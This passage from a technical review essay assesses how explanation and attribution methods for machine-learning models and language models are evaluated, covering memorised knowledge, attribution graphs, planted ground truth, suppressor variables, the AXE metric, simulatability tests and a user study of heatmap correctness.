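| LIME | 0.250 | 0.298 | 0.421 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.240 | 0.037 | 0.225 |
| ESCI | 0.228 | 0.023 | 0.204 |
| String matching | 0.180 | 0.247 | 0.725 |
| Random selection | −0.283 | −0.152 | −0.130 |

Gemma's explanations of its own output are the best by entailment, but by cosine similarity they are worse than a random selection of half the facts, which would give an average gap of 0. String matching moves from fifth place to first. It does well on log-probability because the facts it keeps contain the words the model copied, which makes the original wording likely again. On Llama-3.1-8B, ESCI beats the model's own explanations on all three measures, with an entailment gap of 0.108 against 0.066.

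Rezaee and colleagues treat entailment as their main standard. They argue that token probabilities unfairly favour methods that compute their scores from the same probabilities, and that teacher forcing penalises paraphrases. These are good reasons to prefer newly generated text, although entailment has its own weaknesses.

The gap is biased towards large selections, just as some graph scores are biased towards oversized subgraphs. Selecting the whole prompt gives a perfect score of 1 on the log-probability version, and the researchers keep every sentence that a method scores above zero.

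### Answering from memory

After the researchers removed the facts that ESCI had selected, Gemma's new biographies still scored 0.572 for entailing the original sentence. Rezaee and colleagues attribute such high scores to knowledge stored in a model's weights during training. A model asked about a famous athlete may name the right team even if the prompt no longer mentions it.

Their entailment score can't confirm this. The judging model normally chooses between entailment, contradiction and neither, but the researchers drop "neither" and rescale the other two probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose the new biography doesn't mention the athlete's team, and the model assigns 97% to "neither", 2% to entailment and 1% to contradiction. The score is 0.02 / 0.03 = 0.67, so a fact missing from the biography can score as if it were there.

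Models can also alter facts that the prompt supplies. In one example, the prompt gives a baseball player's birth date as 28 March 1969, and Llama writes 28 March 1968. If Llama copies the date correctly on the next run, the new biography contradicts the original sentence even though nobody removed anything from the prompt. Running the full prompt again would show how much of a score comes from such variation, but neither formula includes that comparison.

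Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, study how a model's memory affects attribution. In their example, a document correctly states that a certain command works in an older version of pandas, a programming library. If the model already knows this, removing the statement doesn't change the answer, and an attribution method gives the statement a score near zero. The two credit registers posed the same problem, but here one of the two sources is the model's memory, which the tester can't remove. Someone who discards low-scoring passages could lose the evidence needed to check the answer.

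They measure changes in accuracy on questions with known answers, instead of changes in wording. For the k passages that an explanation ranks highest,

utility = (accuracy with only those passages − accuracy with no context) / gain

removal impact = (accuracy with full context − accuracy without those passages) / gain

where the gain is the accuracy with the full context minus the accuracy with none. Suppose accuracy is 40% with no context, 80% with all of it, 70% with only the top passages and 60% without them. Utility is 30/40 = 0.75 and removal impact is 20/40 = 0.5. The combined score is the square root of their product, 0.61.

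If the model already scores 78% without any context, adding context gains only two points, so a chance change of one point moves either measure by 0.5. The researchers therefore calculate these scores on a base model that wasn't trained on the relevant documents. With only the top passage selected, the combined scores for Llama 3 8B were 0.61 for TracLLM, 0.38 for ContextCite, 0.31 for AttriBoT and 0.16 for TokenShapley.

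Trinh and colleagues then compared the rankings for the base model with those for a copy trained on the documents. The agreement was between 0.36 and 0.43 on a scale that gives most weight to the top places and reaches 1 for identical rankings. Each context in their new benchmark has six passages, and two unrelated rankings of six passages would average about 0.33. They conclude that the methods are unfaithful, because a passage that supports the answer should keep its score even if the model also knows the fact.

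That conclusion depends on what an attribution is supposed to describe. The trained copy is a different model, and if it answers equally well without the passage, a low score correctly describes how it responds when the passage is removed. Under the Singh framework, that explanation could be sound. It becomes false when someone reads it as "this passage doesn't support the answer", which is a claim about the evidence. Trinh and colleagues are right that a low score alone can't distinguish an irrelevant passage from one the model has already learned. They also tried to adapt the methods to label passages as new or already learned, on 1,987 cybersecurity questions, but the scores couldn't separate the two.

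*Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) describes a simple way to check whether a model is answering from memory. It gives the model the same question with sufficient and insufficient context, and sorts the replies into correct, wrong and "I don't know". A correct reply to insufficient context may come from memory, but it could also be a lucky guess. The benchmark evaluates models rather than explanations, but a tester could use the same comparison before a removal test and keep only the questions that the model can't answer without the evidence. The resulting scores would be easier to interpret but would apply only to those questions.

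### When earlier output becomes input

Each token a model writes becomes part of the input for the next, so a prompt sentence can influence the answer through an intermediate step. Suppose the prompt is "Ana has 3 apples. Ben gives her 4 more. She eats 2. How many are left?" and the model replies "3 + 4 = 7. 7 − 2 = 5." The second calculation may depend on the first two prompt sentences only through the 7.

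Many attribution methods ignore this route. They score the influence of every earlier token on the answer, then discard the scores for tokens the model wrote itself. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) calls these row attributions and proposes CAGE, which passes the discarded influence back to the prompt. CAGE builds a graph whose nodes are pieces of text, whereas the nodes in Anthropic's graphs are features inside the model.

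CAGE takes the scores from an existing method, sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest so that the influences on each generated sentence sum to 1. If W is the table of these influences, the total influence along all routes is

W + W² + W³ + … = W(I − W)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix, W² covers routes with one intermediate sentence, W³ routes with two, and so on. Suppose the first calculation gets half its influence from each of the first two prompt sentences, and the final one gets 0.6 from the first calculation and 0.4 from "She eats 2." A row attribution credits only "She eats 2." CAGE gives that sentence 0.4 and the first two 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 each.

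The rescaling keeps the numbers stable but forces the prompt's shares to sum to 1. If the model had memorised this puzzle and barely used the prompt, CAGE would still divide all the credit among the prompt sentences. Setting negative scores to zero hides any sentence that made the answer less likely. Walker and Ewetz present the graph as a simplified account of influence, not as the model's internal computation.

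They tested CAGE with five underlying attribution methods and four models of three to eight billion parameters. The tasks were repeating facts from a list, solving arithmetic problems and answering questions that require several steps. The main evidence comes from two deletion metrics, RISE and MAS, where lower scores are better. RISE is the deletion test described earlier for images, here with end-of-sequence tokens replacing the removed prompt sentences. MAS is a variant that also accounts for the sizes of the attributions.

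| Tests | CAGE better than row attribution | Average improvement | Largest improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and fact lists, larger models | 40 of 40 | 11% | 30% |
| Questions and fact lists, smaller models | 40 of 40 | 11% | 28% |
| Arithmetic, all four models | 40 of 40 | 16% | 37% |

Some of these wins are very small. With Qwen 3 8B, one RISE score improved only from 0.185 to 0.184 on fact lists, while another improved from 0.305 to 0.230 on the multi-step questions. One of the underlying methods compares the model's whole probability distribution over the next token before and after a removal, which is closer to what Amara and colleagues wanted, at least for single tokens. CAGE improved its scores too, but usually by less.

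### Better attribution or a better fit to the test

CAGE's results on the deletion tests are consistent, but what they mean depends on which probability the tester measures. In the apple puzzle, suppose each calculation has a probability of 0.9 with the full prompt. Removing "Ana has 3 apples" lowers the first calculation's probability to 0.1 but doesn't affect the second's as long as "3 + 4 = 7" stays in place. Removing "She eats 2" lowers only the second's, to 0.2.

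| Sentence removed | Probability of the whole reply | Probability of the final calculation, with the first kept | Answer in a new reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.81 | 0.9 | 5 |
| Ana has 3 apples. | 0.09 | 0.9 | 2 |
| She eats 2. | 0.18 | 0.2 | 7 |

If the test measures the whole reply, Ana's apples matter most, and a method that traces influence through intermediate steps has an advantage. A row attribution for the final calculation would do badly, partly because it explains only that calculation. If the test measures only the final calculation and leaves the first calculation in place, the row attribution is exactly right, and the extra credit CAGE gives Ana's apples counts against it. Walker and Ewetz describe the measured quantity as the probability of the original output, which could fit either reading. On the narrower reading, CAGE's wins would suggest that the models use the prompt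 directly even when an intermediate result is available.

The deletion tests can't settle this alone, because teacher forcing never lets the model make a different calculation. The CAGE paper also uses these metrics to support its design. On Qwen 3 14B, for example, CAGE improved one RISE score from 0.179 with row attribution to 0.139, but without the rescaling the score was 0.183, slightly worse than row attribution. This shows that the rescaling helps on this test, but it is weaker evidence that the rescaling describes the model's reasoning more accurately.

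Walker and Ewetz ran a separate check on the arithmetic problems by inserting irrelevant sentences. Their coverage score is the fraction of original sentences whose share of the attribution is between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share. CAGE scored higher in 17 of 20 comparisons, with an average improvement of 40%. It raised coverage from 0.196 to 0.458 with one underlying method on Qwen 3 4B.

However, this score rewards spreading credit evenly across sentences. The paper's example problem alternates four real sentences with three irrelevant ones, so an explanation that weights every sentence equally gives each 1/7, or 0.143. The accepted range for a real sentence is 0.125 to 0.375, so this explanation gets a perfect score of 1 without running the model or distinguishing real sentences from irrelevant ones. The highest average that any method achieved was 0.635. Since CAGE often spreads credit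 over more of the prompt, some of its improvement could come from spreading alone.

A stronger test would have the model write a new reply after each removal and check whether the final number changes. Arithmetic suits this test because it is easy to recognise "5" and "5 apples are left" as the same answer. In the apple puzzle, removing either sentence changes the answer, so both should receive credit, as CAGE predicts.

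## Known answers and prediction tests as alternatives

Removal tests need a replacement for what is removed, counterfactuals need a distance measure, and tests of generated text need a scalarizer. Two other checks seem to avoid these choices. The first compares an explanation with an answer already known to be right. The second measures whether an explanation helps a person or another model predict the original model's outputs. The second check also suits explanations in ordinary language, for which Dembinsky and colleagues found that only two groups of metrics had been reported.

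### Planting an answer in the data

Real data rarely come with a known correct explanation. *Evaluating the Correctness of Explainable AI Algorithms for Classification* (Yalcin, Fan and Liu, 2021) reports that LIME and SHAP chose different top features for 1,527 of the 3,916 poisonous mushrooms in a well-known dataset, and nothing in the data showed which method was right.

Yalcin and colleagues therefore generated their own data. In one example, each string consists of two-symbol blocks, and a string is positive if the same block occurs more than twice. The string 11000000 contains the block 00 three times, so it is positive, and its last six symbols are the correct explanation. SHAP's explanations matched the correct ones better than LIME's did. The match also improved with the accuracy of the classifier. A classifier that hasn't learned the rule can't be relying on it, so a poor match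 may be due to the classifier rather than the explanation method.

*EXACT* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) presents a platform that does the same for images. Some of its images contain a T-shaped or L-shaped figure against noise or a photograph. Others are brain scans of healthy adults with artificial lesions added, which the model must classify as round or irregular. The planted shape is the correct explanation, and one score is the share of the total attribution that falls on it. In the studies behind the platform, popular explanation methods often struggled to beat random maps, and some did worse than simple edge detection.

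### Suppressor variables

Clark and colleagues are especially concerned with suppressor variables, which improve predictions despite having no statistical relationship with the target. Suppose a model must distinguish heavy parcels (4 kg) from light ones (2 kg). Each parcel sits in a tray that weighs 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 kg, and all combinations are equally common. The model receives the combined weight of the parcel and tray, and the weight of the tray alone.

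You can't tell anything about the parcel from the tray's weight alone. But a reading of 6 kg could mean a heavy parcel in a 2 kg tray or a light one in a 4 kg tray, so the best model subtracts the tray's weight from the reading.

For the heavy parcel in the 2 kg tray, the model estimates 6 − 2 = 4. The average row has a reading of 6 and a tray weight of 3, for an estimate of 3. The parcel's reading is average, so it contributes 0, and the tray contributes +1. All the credit goes to the tray, which is unrelated to what the model is meant to predict. In a photograph, background pixels can play the same role if a model uses them to correct for the lighting.

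*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) derives exact formulas for a similar two-variable problem. Many popular methods give the suppressor some importance, while several give it none because they account for the correlation between the two features.

Which group is right depends on whether an explanation should describe the data or the model. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) defines an important feature as one that is statistically dependent on the target. By that definition, the explanation of the parcel is entirely wrong, and its share of attribution on the right feature is 0. In the Singh framework, the same explanation is sound, as is one that credits shoe size when the lender's formula uses it. A method that gave the tray no importance would correctly reflect that the tray is statistically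 independent of the target, but it would misdescribe this model, which uses the tray.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) points out that a counterfactual may change a suppressor, a variable that has no effect on the real target. For example, if a model estimates a parcel's weight by subtracting the tray's weight from the scale reading, entering a lower tray weight raises the estimate but doesn't change the parcel's actual weight.

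### What the model learned instead

A planted answer describes how the tester made the data. If the model learned something else, a correct explanation of the model gets a low score. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that models use suppressors in practice, and that a model may use only part of the planted answer.

In one of their tasks, pictures of one class have a T near the top left and pictures of the other have an L near the bottom right. Both places count as important in every picture, since the absence of one shape is as informative as the presence of the other. A network could solve the task by checking only for the T. An explanation that marks only the T's position would then be correct, and all its attribution would fall on planted pixels. But its precision, another of the platform's scores, would be only about 0.5, because it marks half of the pixels that count as important.

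Graphs have the same problem. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) summarises three faults that Faber and colleagues found in graph benchmarks in 2021:

- Suppose graphs of class 0 contain a triangle and graphs of class 1 contain a square. A network can answer "class 0" unless it finds a square. It never uses the triangle, so no sound explanation would highlight it.
- A trivial explanation, such as the nodes nearest to the one under study, may match the planted answer without any connection to the network's calculations.
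- A badly trained network may not have learned the pattern at all.

Faber and colleagues still recommend synthetic data, and built three data sets to avoid these faults. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) examines a popular benchmark in which the planted answer is a "house", a square with a triangle on top. For several types of node, the square or the triangle alone led to the correct prediction nearly as often as the whole house. The paper proposes searching for the most compact pattern that works for the network under study. This takes more computation but makes the answer specific to that network.

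*BAGEL* (2022), another graph benchmark, also warns that it isn't always clear whether a model used the planted answer. *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (2022) calls agreement with a planted answer "plausibility" and uses "fidelity" only for agreement with the network's own prediction.

The two can still coincide. On three graph data sets with accepted answers, *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) found that scores for necessity and sufficiency correlated strongly with scores for matching those answers. This suggests that planted answers can be a reasonable guide when networks learn the intended pattern, as they apparently did there. In the artificial time series described earlier, however, removal scores and location scores barely agreed.

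### Taking the answer from the model

A tester can avoid the objection completely by writing the model as well as creating the data, as with the lender's formula. But hand-written rules are only useful for testing explanation methods that work from inputs and outputs alone, and many methods need a neural network's gradients.

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, offer a more general reply. They distinguish a known answer about the data from one about the model, and measure the second. The true importance of a part S of the input x is

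g = f(x) − f(x without S)

where f is the trained model's output. Their data come from FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated birds with six parts: beak, eye, feet, tail, wings and body. Because a computer draws the birds, it can leave out a wing without leaving a grey patch. The training images include birds with missing parts, so such birds aren't off-distribution.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended this approach to three kinds of data:

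- **Black-and-white images** show the birds' silhouettes, in 47 classes.
- **Time series** trace each silhouette's outline as a list of distances from its centre, with up to 1,251 readings. To remove a wing from the series, the researchers remove it from the silhouette and trace the outline again.
- **Tables** have three columns with values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. "Removing" a feature means lowering its value by one step.

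The main score is similarity. It scales the true importances and the explanation's importances so that each set sums to 1, then adds up the smaller of the two values for each feature. If the true importances are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the explanation gives 0.7, 0.3 and 0, the similarity is 0.5 + 0.3 + 0 = 0.8.

The researchers tested nine methods, counting two versions of T-SHAP, which adapts SHAP to time series. Gradient uses the slope of the model's output with respect to the input. RISE, from the paper that introduced the deletion test, combines the model's outputs on many randomly masked copies of the input. LORE normally produces rules, which the researchers converted into importance scores.

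| Method | Images | Time series | Table |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | – | 0.636 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.380 | – | 0.642 |
| Gradient | 0.378 | – | 0.980 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.522 | – |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.342 | 0.007 | 0.601 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.442 | 0.560 |
| T-SHAP, windows | – | 0.424 | – |
| T-SHAP, regions | – | 0.386 | – |
| LORE | – | – | 0.784 |

Only LIME and Kernel SHAP ran on all three kinds of data. LIME came last on images and the table but second on time series. Kernel SHAP beat LIME on images and the table but was almost completely wrong on time series. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues suggest that Kernel SHAP did badly there because it treated every reading as a separate feature, whereas on images it scored superpixels. The ranking may therefore have changed as much because of how the data was divided into features as because of the kind of data.

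The image scores are close together, and for the top three methods the standard deviation across pictures is more than 0.4. The order reverses on a measure of how well the explanation separates important pixels from randomly chosen ones. LIME came first on that measure with 0.932, and Gradient scored 0.500, the level of a random map. LIME's superpixels separate the bird from the background, which raises its score on this measure even if LIME assigns importance to the wrong part of the bird.

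Similarity is also biased against explanations that focus on a few pixels within a part, because the framework gives every pixel in a part the same importance. If only the wing matters and it has 100 pixels, each pixel has an importance of 0.01. An explanation that puts all its weight on 10 of them highlights the right part, but its similarity is only 10 × 0.01 = 0.1.

Gradient's result in the table is nearly perfect partly because the test measures the change in output after a tiny step, which is almost the same as the slope. Other methods measure something different. For the lender whose score drops only between debts of 10 and 12, lowering a debt of 20 by one step doesn't change the score, so debt's "true" importance would be 0. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline would give −20, which is correct for that baseline, but the test would penalize it.

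The problem of redundant features also affects this framework. If either the wing or the beak alone is enough for the bird model, both get a "true" importance of 0.

An explanation of the time-series model could still be right or wrong even though the model performed poorly, with an F1 score of 0.63, because the researchers measured importance from the model's actual outputs.

### Scoring without a known answer

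In *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) propose giving up known answers altogether. They argue that an explanation's score should depend on the specific input and model, but not on how the model treats unrealistic inputs.

Many benchmarks fail the first requirement because they use a linear model's coefficients as the right answer for every row. The first lender's coefficients are the same for everyone, but income's contribution, measured from the average row, is −5 for one applicant and zero for an applicant with average income. Planted answers fail the second requirement because they stay the same whatever the model learned. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues' answers meet both requirements because they come from the model's outputs for each input.

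Rawal and colleagues' own metric, AXE, has three steps:

1. Take the features that the explanation ranks highest for a row.
2. Find the rows of real data that are nearest on those features alone.
3. Use the model's outputs for those neighbours to guess its output for the original row.

The score is the share of rows for which the guess is right. Suppose a table has four clusters of points, around (2, 2), (−2, 2), (−2, −2) and (2, −2), and a model outputs 1 whenever the first feature is positive. The points closest to (2, 2) on the first feature all receive a 1, but only about half of those closest on the second feature do. AXE therefore gives a higher score to an explanation that ranks the first feature higher. A test that makes small changes to the input shows no difference between the features, because the output stays the same unless the first feature crosses zero.

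The researchers also tested AXE on models built to mislead LIME or SHAP. Each model based its decisions on a protected attribute, such as race, but responded to the artificial rows these methods generate so that a harmless feature looked important. The researchers wrote accurate and misleading explanations by hand and checked whether each metric scored the accurate ones higher. AXE did so in all 10 cases. A metric that alters the features an explanation ranks highest failed in three, and one that alters the lowest-ranked features failed in seven.

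However, AXE measures whether a feature predicts the model's output, not whether the model uses it. For the lender that looked only at debt, the number of credit cards matched 95 of 100 decisions. With enough neighbours, an explanation that named the number of cards would get an AXE score of 0.95, close to the perfect score for an explanation that named debt.

AXE can also miss features that work together. For the parcel with a reading of 6 and a tray of 2, neither number alone predicts the model's answer, so each scores at chance, even though the two together determine it. Rawal and colleagues limit their claims to tables. Photographs that are nearest neighbours at a particular pixel may have nothing else in common.

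### Predicting the model's answers

Simulatability tests whether an explanation helps someone predict the model's outputs. Sun and colleagues used it to compare tokens with phrases as explanations, but it works for explanations of any form. It is especially useful for explanations in words, such as "the passage doesn't mention that office," which can't be tested by removing them from the input and checking whether the output changes.

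Other ways of scoring such explanations have weaknesses. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, argue that comparing them with human explanations rewards them for resembling what a person would write, whether or not they are true of the model. Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, found that different faithfulness metrics for explanations in words can give substantially different results.

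Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, used simulatability to compare attributions put into words with models' own rationales. They built 1,204 pairs of questions from SQuAD 2.0, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages that includes some the passage can't answer. Three open models of seven to eight billion parameters answered both questions in each pair. GPT-5-mini then predicted the model's second answer in two phases:

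1. It saw the first question, the model's answer to it and the second question.
2. It saw the same material plus an explanation of the first answer.

The gain is the increase in exactly correct predictions, in percentage points.

| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning written before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most important sentence, quoted | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
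| The same sentence and its most important word | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Explanation written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Most important sentence and words, paraphrased | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Most important word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

In one case, the second question was when the "Office of Eastern Medicine" was founded. Without an explanation, GPT-5-mini guessed a year. After seeing the model's reasoning that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, GPT-5-mini correctly predicted that the model would decline to answer. In another case, the reasoning led GPT-5-mini to predict that the model would give no answer, but the model had given a name.

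### Leaks and strong predictors

An explanation can help a predictor simply by revealing the answer. "The review is positive because the reviewer liked the film" makes the model's label easy to predict but explains very little. Hase and colleagues therefore separate explanations that reveal the output on their own from those that don't, calculate the predictor's gain for each group and average the two. Suppose 90 explanations leak the output and produce a gain of 40 points, while 10 don't leak it and produce none. The ordinary average is 36 points and the adjusted average is 20. The 10 non-leaking explanations get half the weight in the adjusted average, and *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) warns that the correction can still fail when leakage is frequent.

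Hong and Roth reduce this risk by asking about a second question, so repeating the first answer doesn't usually help. But the prompts they print for GPT-5-mini don't include the passage. A quoted sentence therefore gives the predictor text that only the model had read, which could produce a gain even if the sentence didn't influence the model.

Their control experiment suggests that this is only a partial explanation. For Llama, a randomly chosen sentence produced a gain of 4.5 points, compared with 16.9 for the sentence the attribution method picked. However, if the predictor benefited mainly from learning which sentence mattered, a paraphrase should have helped almost as much as a quotation. The paraphrases identify the same evidence but leave out some of its content, and most of the gain disappears. The format also has an effect, since naming one important word after the full quotation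 nearly halved the gain for Llama.

The models' reasoning raises the same doubt. Hong and Roth gave GPT-5-mini one model's reasoning and asked it to predict another model's answers:

| Source of the reasoning | Predicting Llama | Predicting Mistral | Predicting Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 24.0 | 16.3 | 20.1 |
| Mistral | 19.0 | 18.4 | 21.8 |
| Qwen | 22.8 | 17.4 | 22.3 |

Each model's own reasoning works best, but only by 0.4 to 5.0 points. Most of the gain therefore comes from information about the passage and the task, which would help predict any competent model. Hong and Roth reach the same conclusion. The small advantage of a model's own reasoning is better evidence about that model than the full gain of about 20 points.

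The gain also depends on who is predicting. An explanation can add at most 5 points for someone who already predicts 95% of a model's answers, but it might take a weaker predictor from 50% to 80%. When Hong and Roth used DeepSeek-R1 to predict Llama's answers, the gain fell from 16.9 to 3.9 for the quoted sentence and from 24.0 to 17.9 for reasoning.

They also trained a smaller model to imitate each model's answers, with or without its explanations as extra training material, then tested it on new questions without any explanations. Attributions in the three quoted formats now made almost no difference (−1.0 to 0.2 points). Training on reasoning still added 15.3 points for Llama and 3.3 for Mistral.

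High simulatability doesn't guarantee soundness either, since the false explanation about credit cards would also help someone predict most of that lender's decisions.

### Whether more correct explanations help people

The predictors in those tests were language models. Researchers tend to assume that a higher correctness score means a better explanation for people. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption with 200 participants in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* Each participant saw artificial time series of 200 readings and predicted whether a simulated AI would label them A or B. The AI always labeled a series A if it had a planted peak and B if it had a planted valley. The rest of the series had peaks and valleys of similar size, so the planted one was hard to spot without help.

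A heatmap highlighted a stretch of each series. In the fully correct condition, it covered the planted peak or valley, which was 30 readings long. In the other conditions, the researchers shifted it sideways so that it overlapped the peak or valley by 85%, 70% or 55%. Even a correct heatmap showed only where to look, so participants still had to work out what the shape there meant. They had 20 practice rounds with feedback, then 20 test rounds without feedback.

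| Correctness | Participants | Average accuracy | Described the right pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% correctness than at 100%. It did not detectably drop between 70% and 55%, and the data rule out a drop of 10 points or more. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. A 15-point difference in correctness between two explanation methods therefore might or might not matter to users.

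The averages do not show how unevenly participants performed. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of the 51 participants predicted at least 80% of the labels, while many others stayed near chance. When the heatmaps were 70% or 55% correct, nobody predicted more than 75% of the labels. Less correct heatmaps mainly reduced the number of people who worked out how to use them.

Predicting the labels successfully didn't show that participants understood the rule. Of the 23 who succeeded, only 12 described the right pattern afterwards, while nine described a wrong one and two reported none. The other 11 may have learned to use the heatmap without grasping the rule, or they may have struggled to put it into words.

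The experiment covers one simple task and one kind of error, a shifted heatmap. It also had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether the worst heatmaps were useless or misleading. Participants' own ratings poorly reflected their performance. In the 70% group, 40% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked, as did 37% in the 55% group and 59% in the fully correct group. This suggests that many people don't notice when an explanation is wrong.
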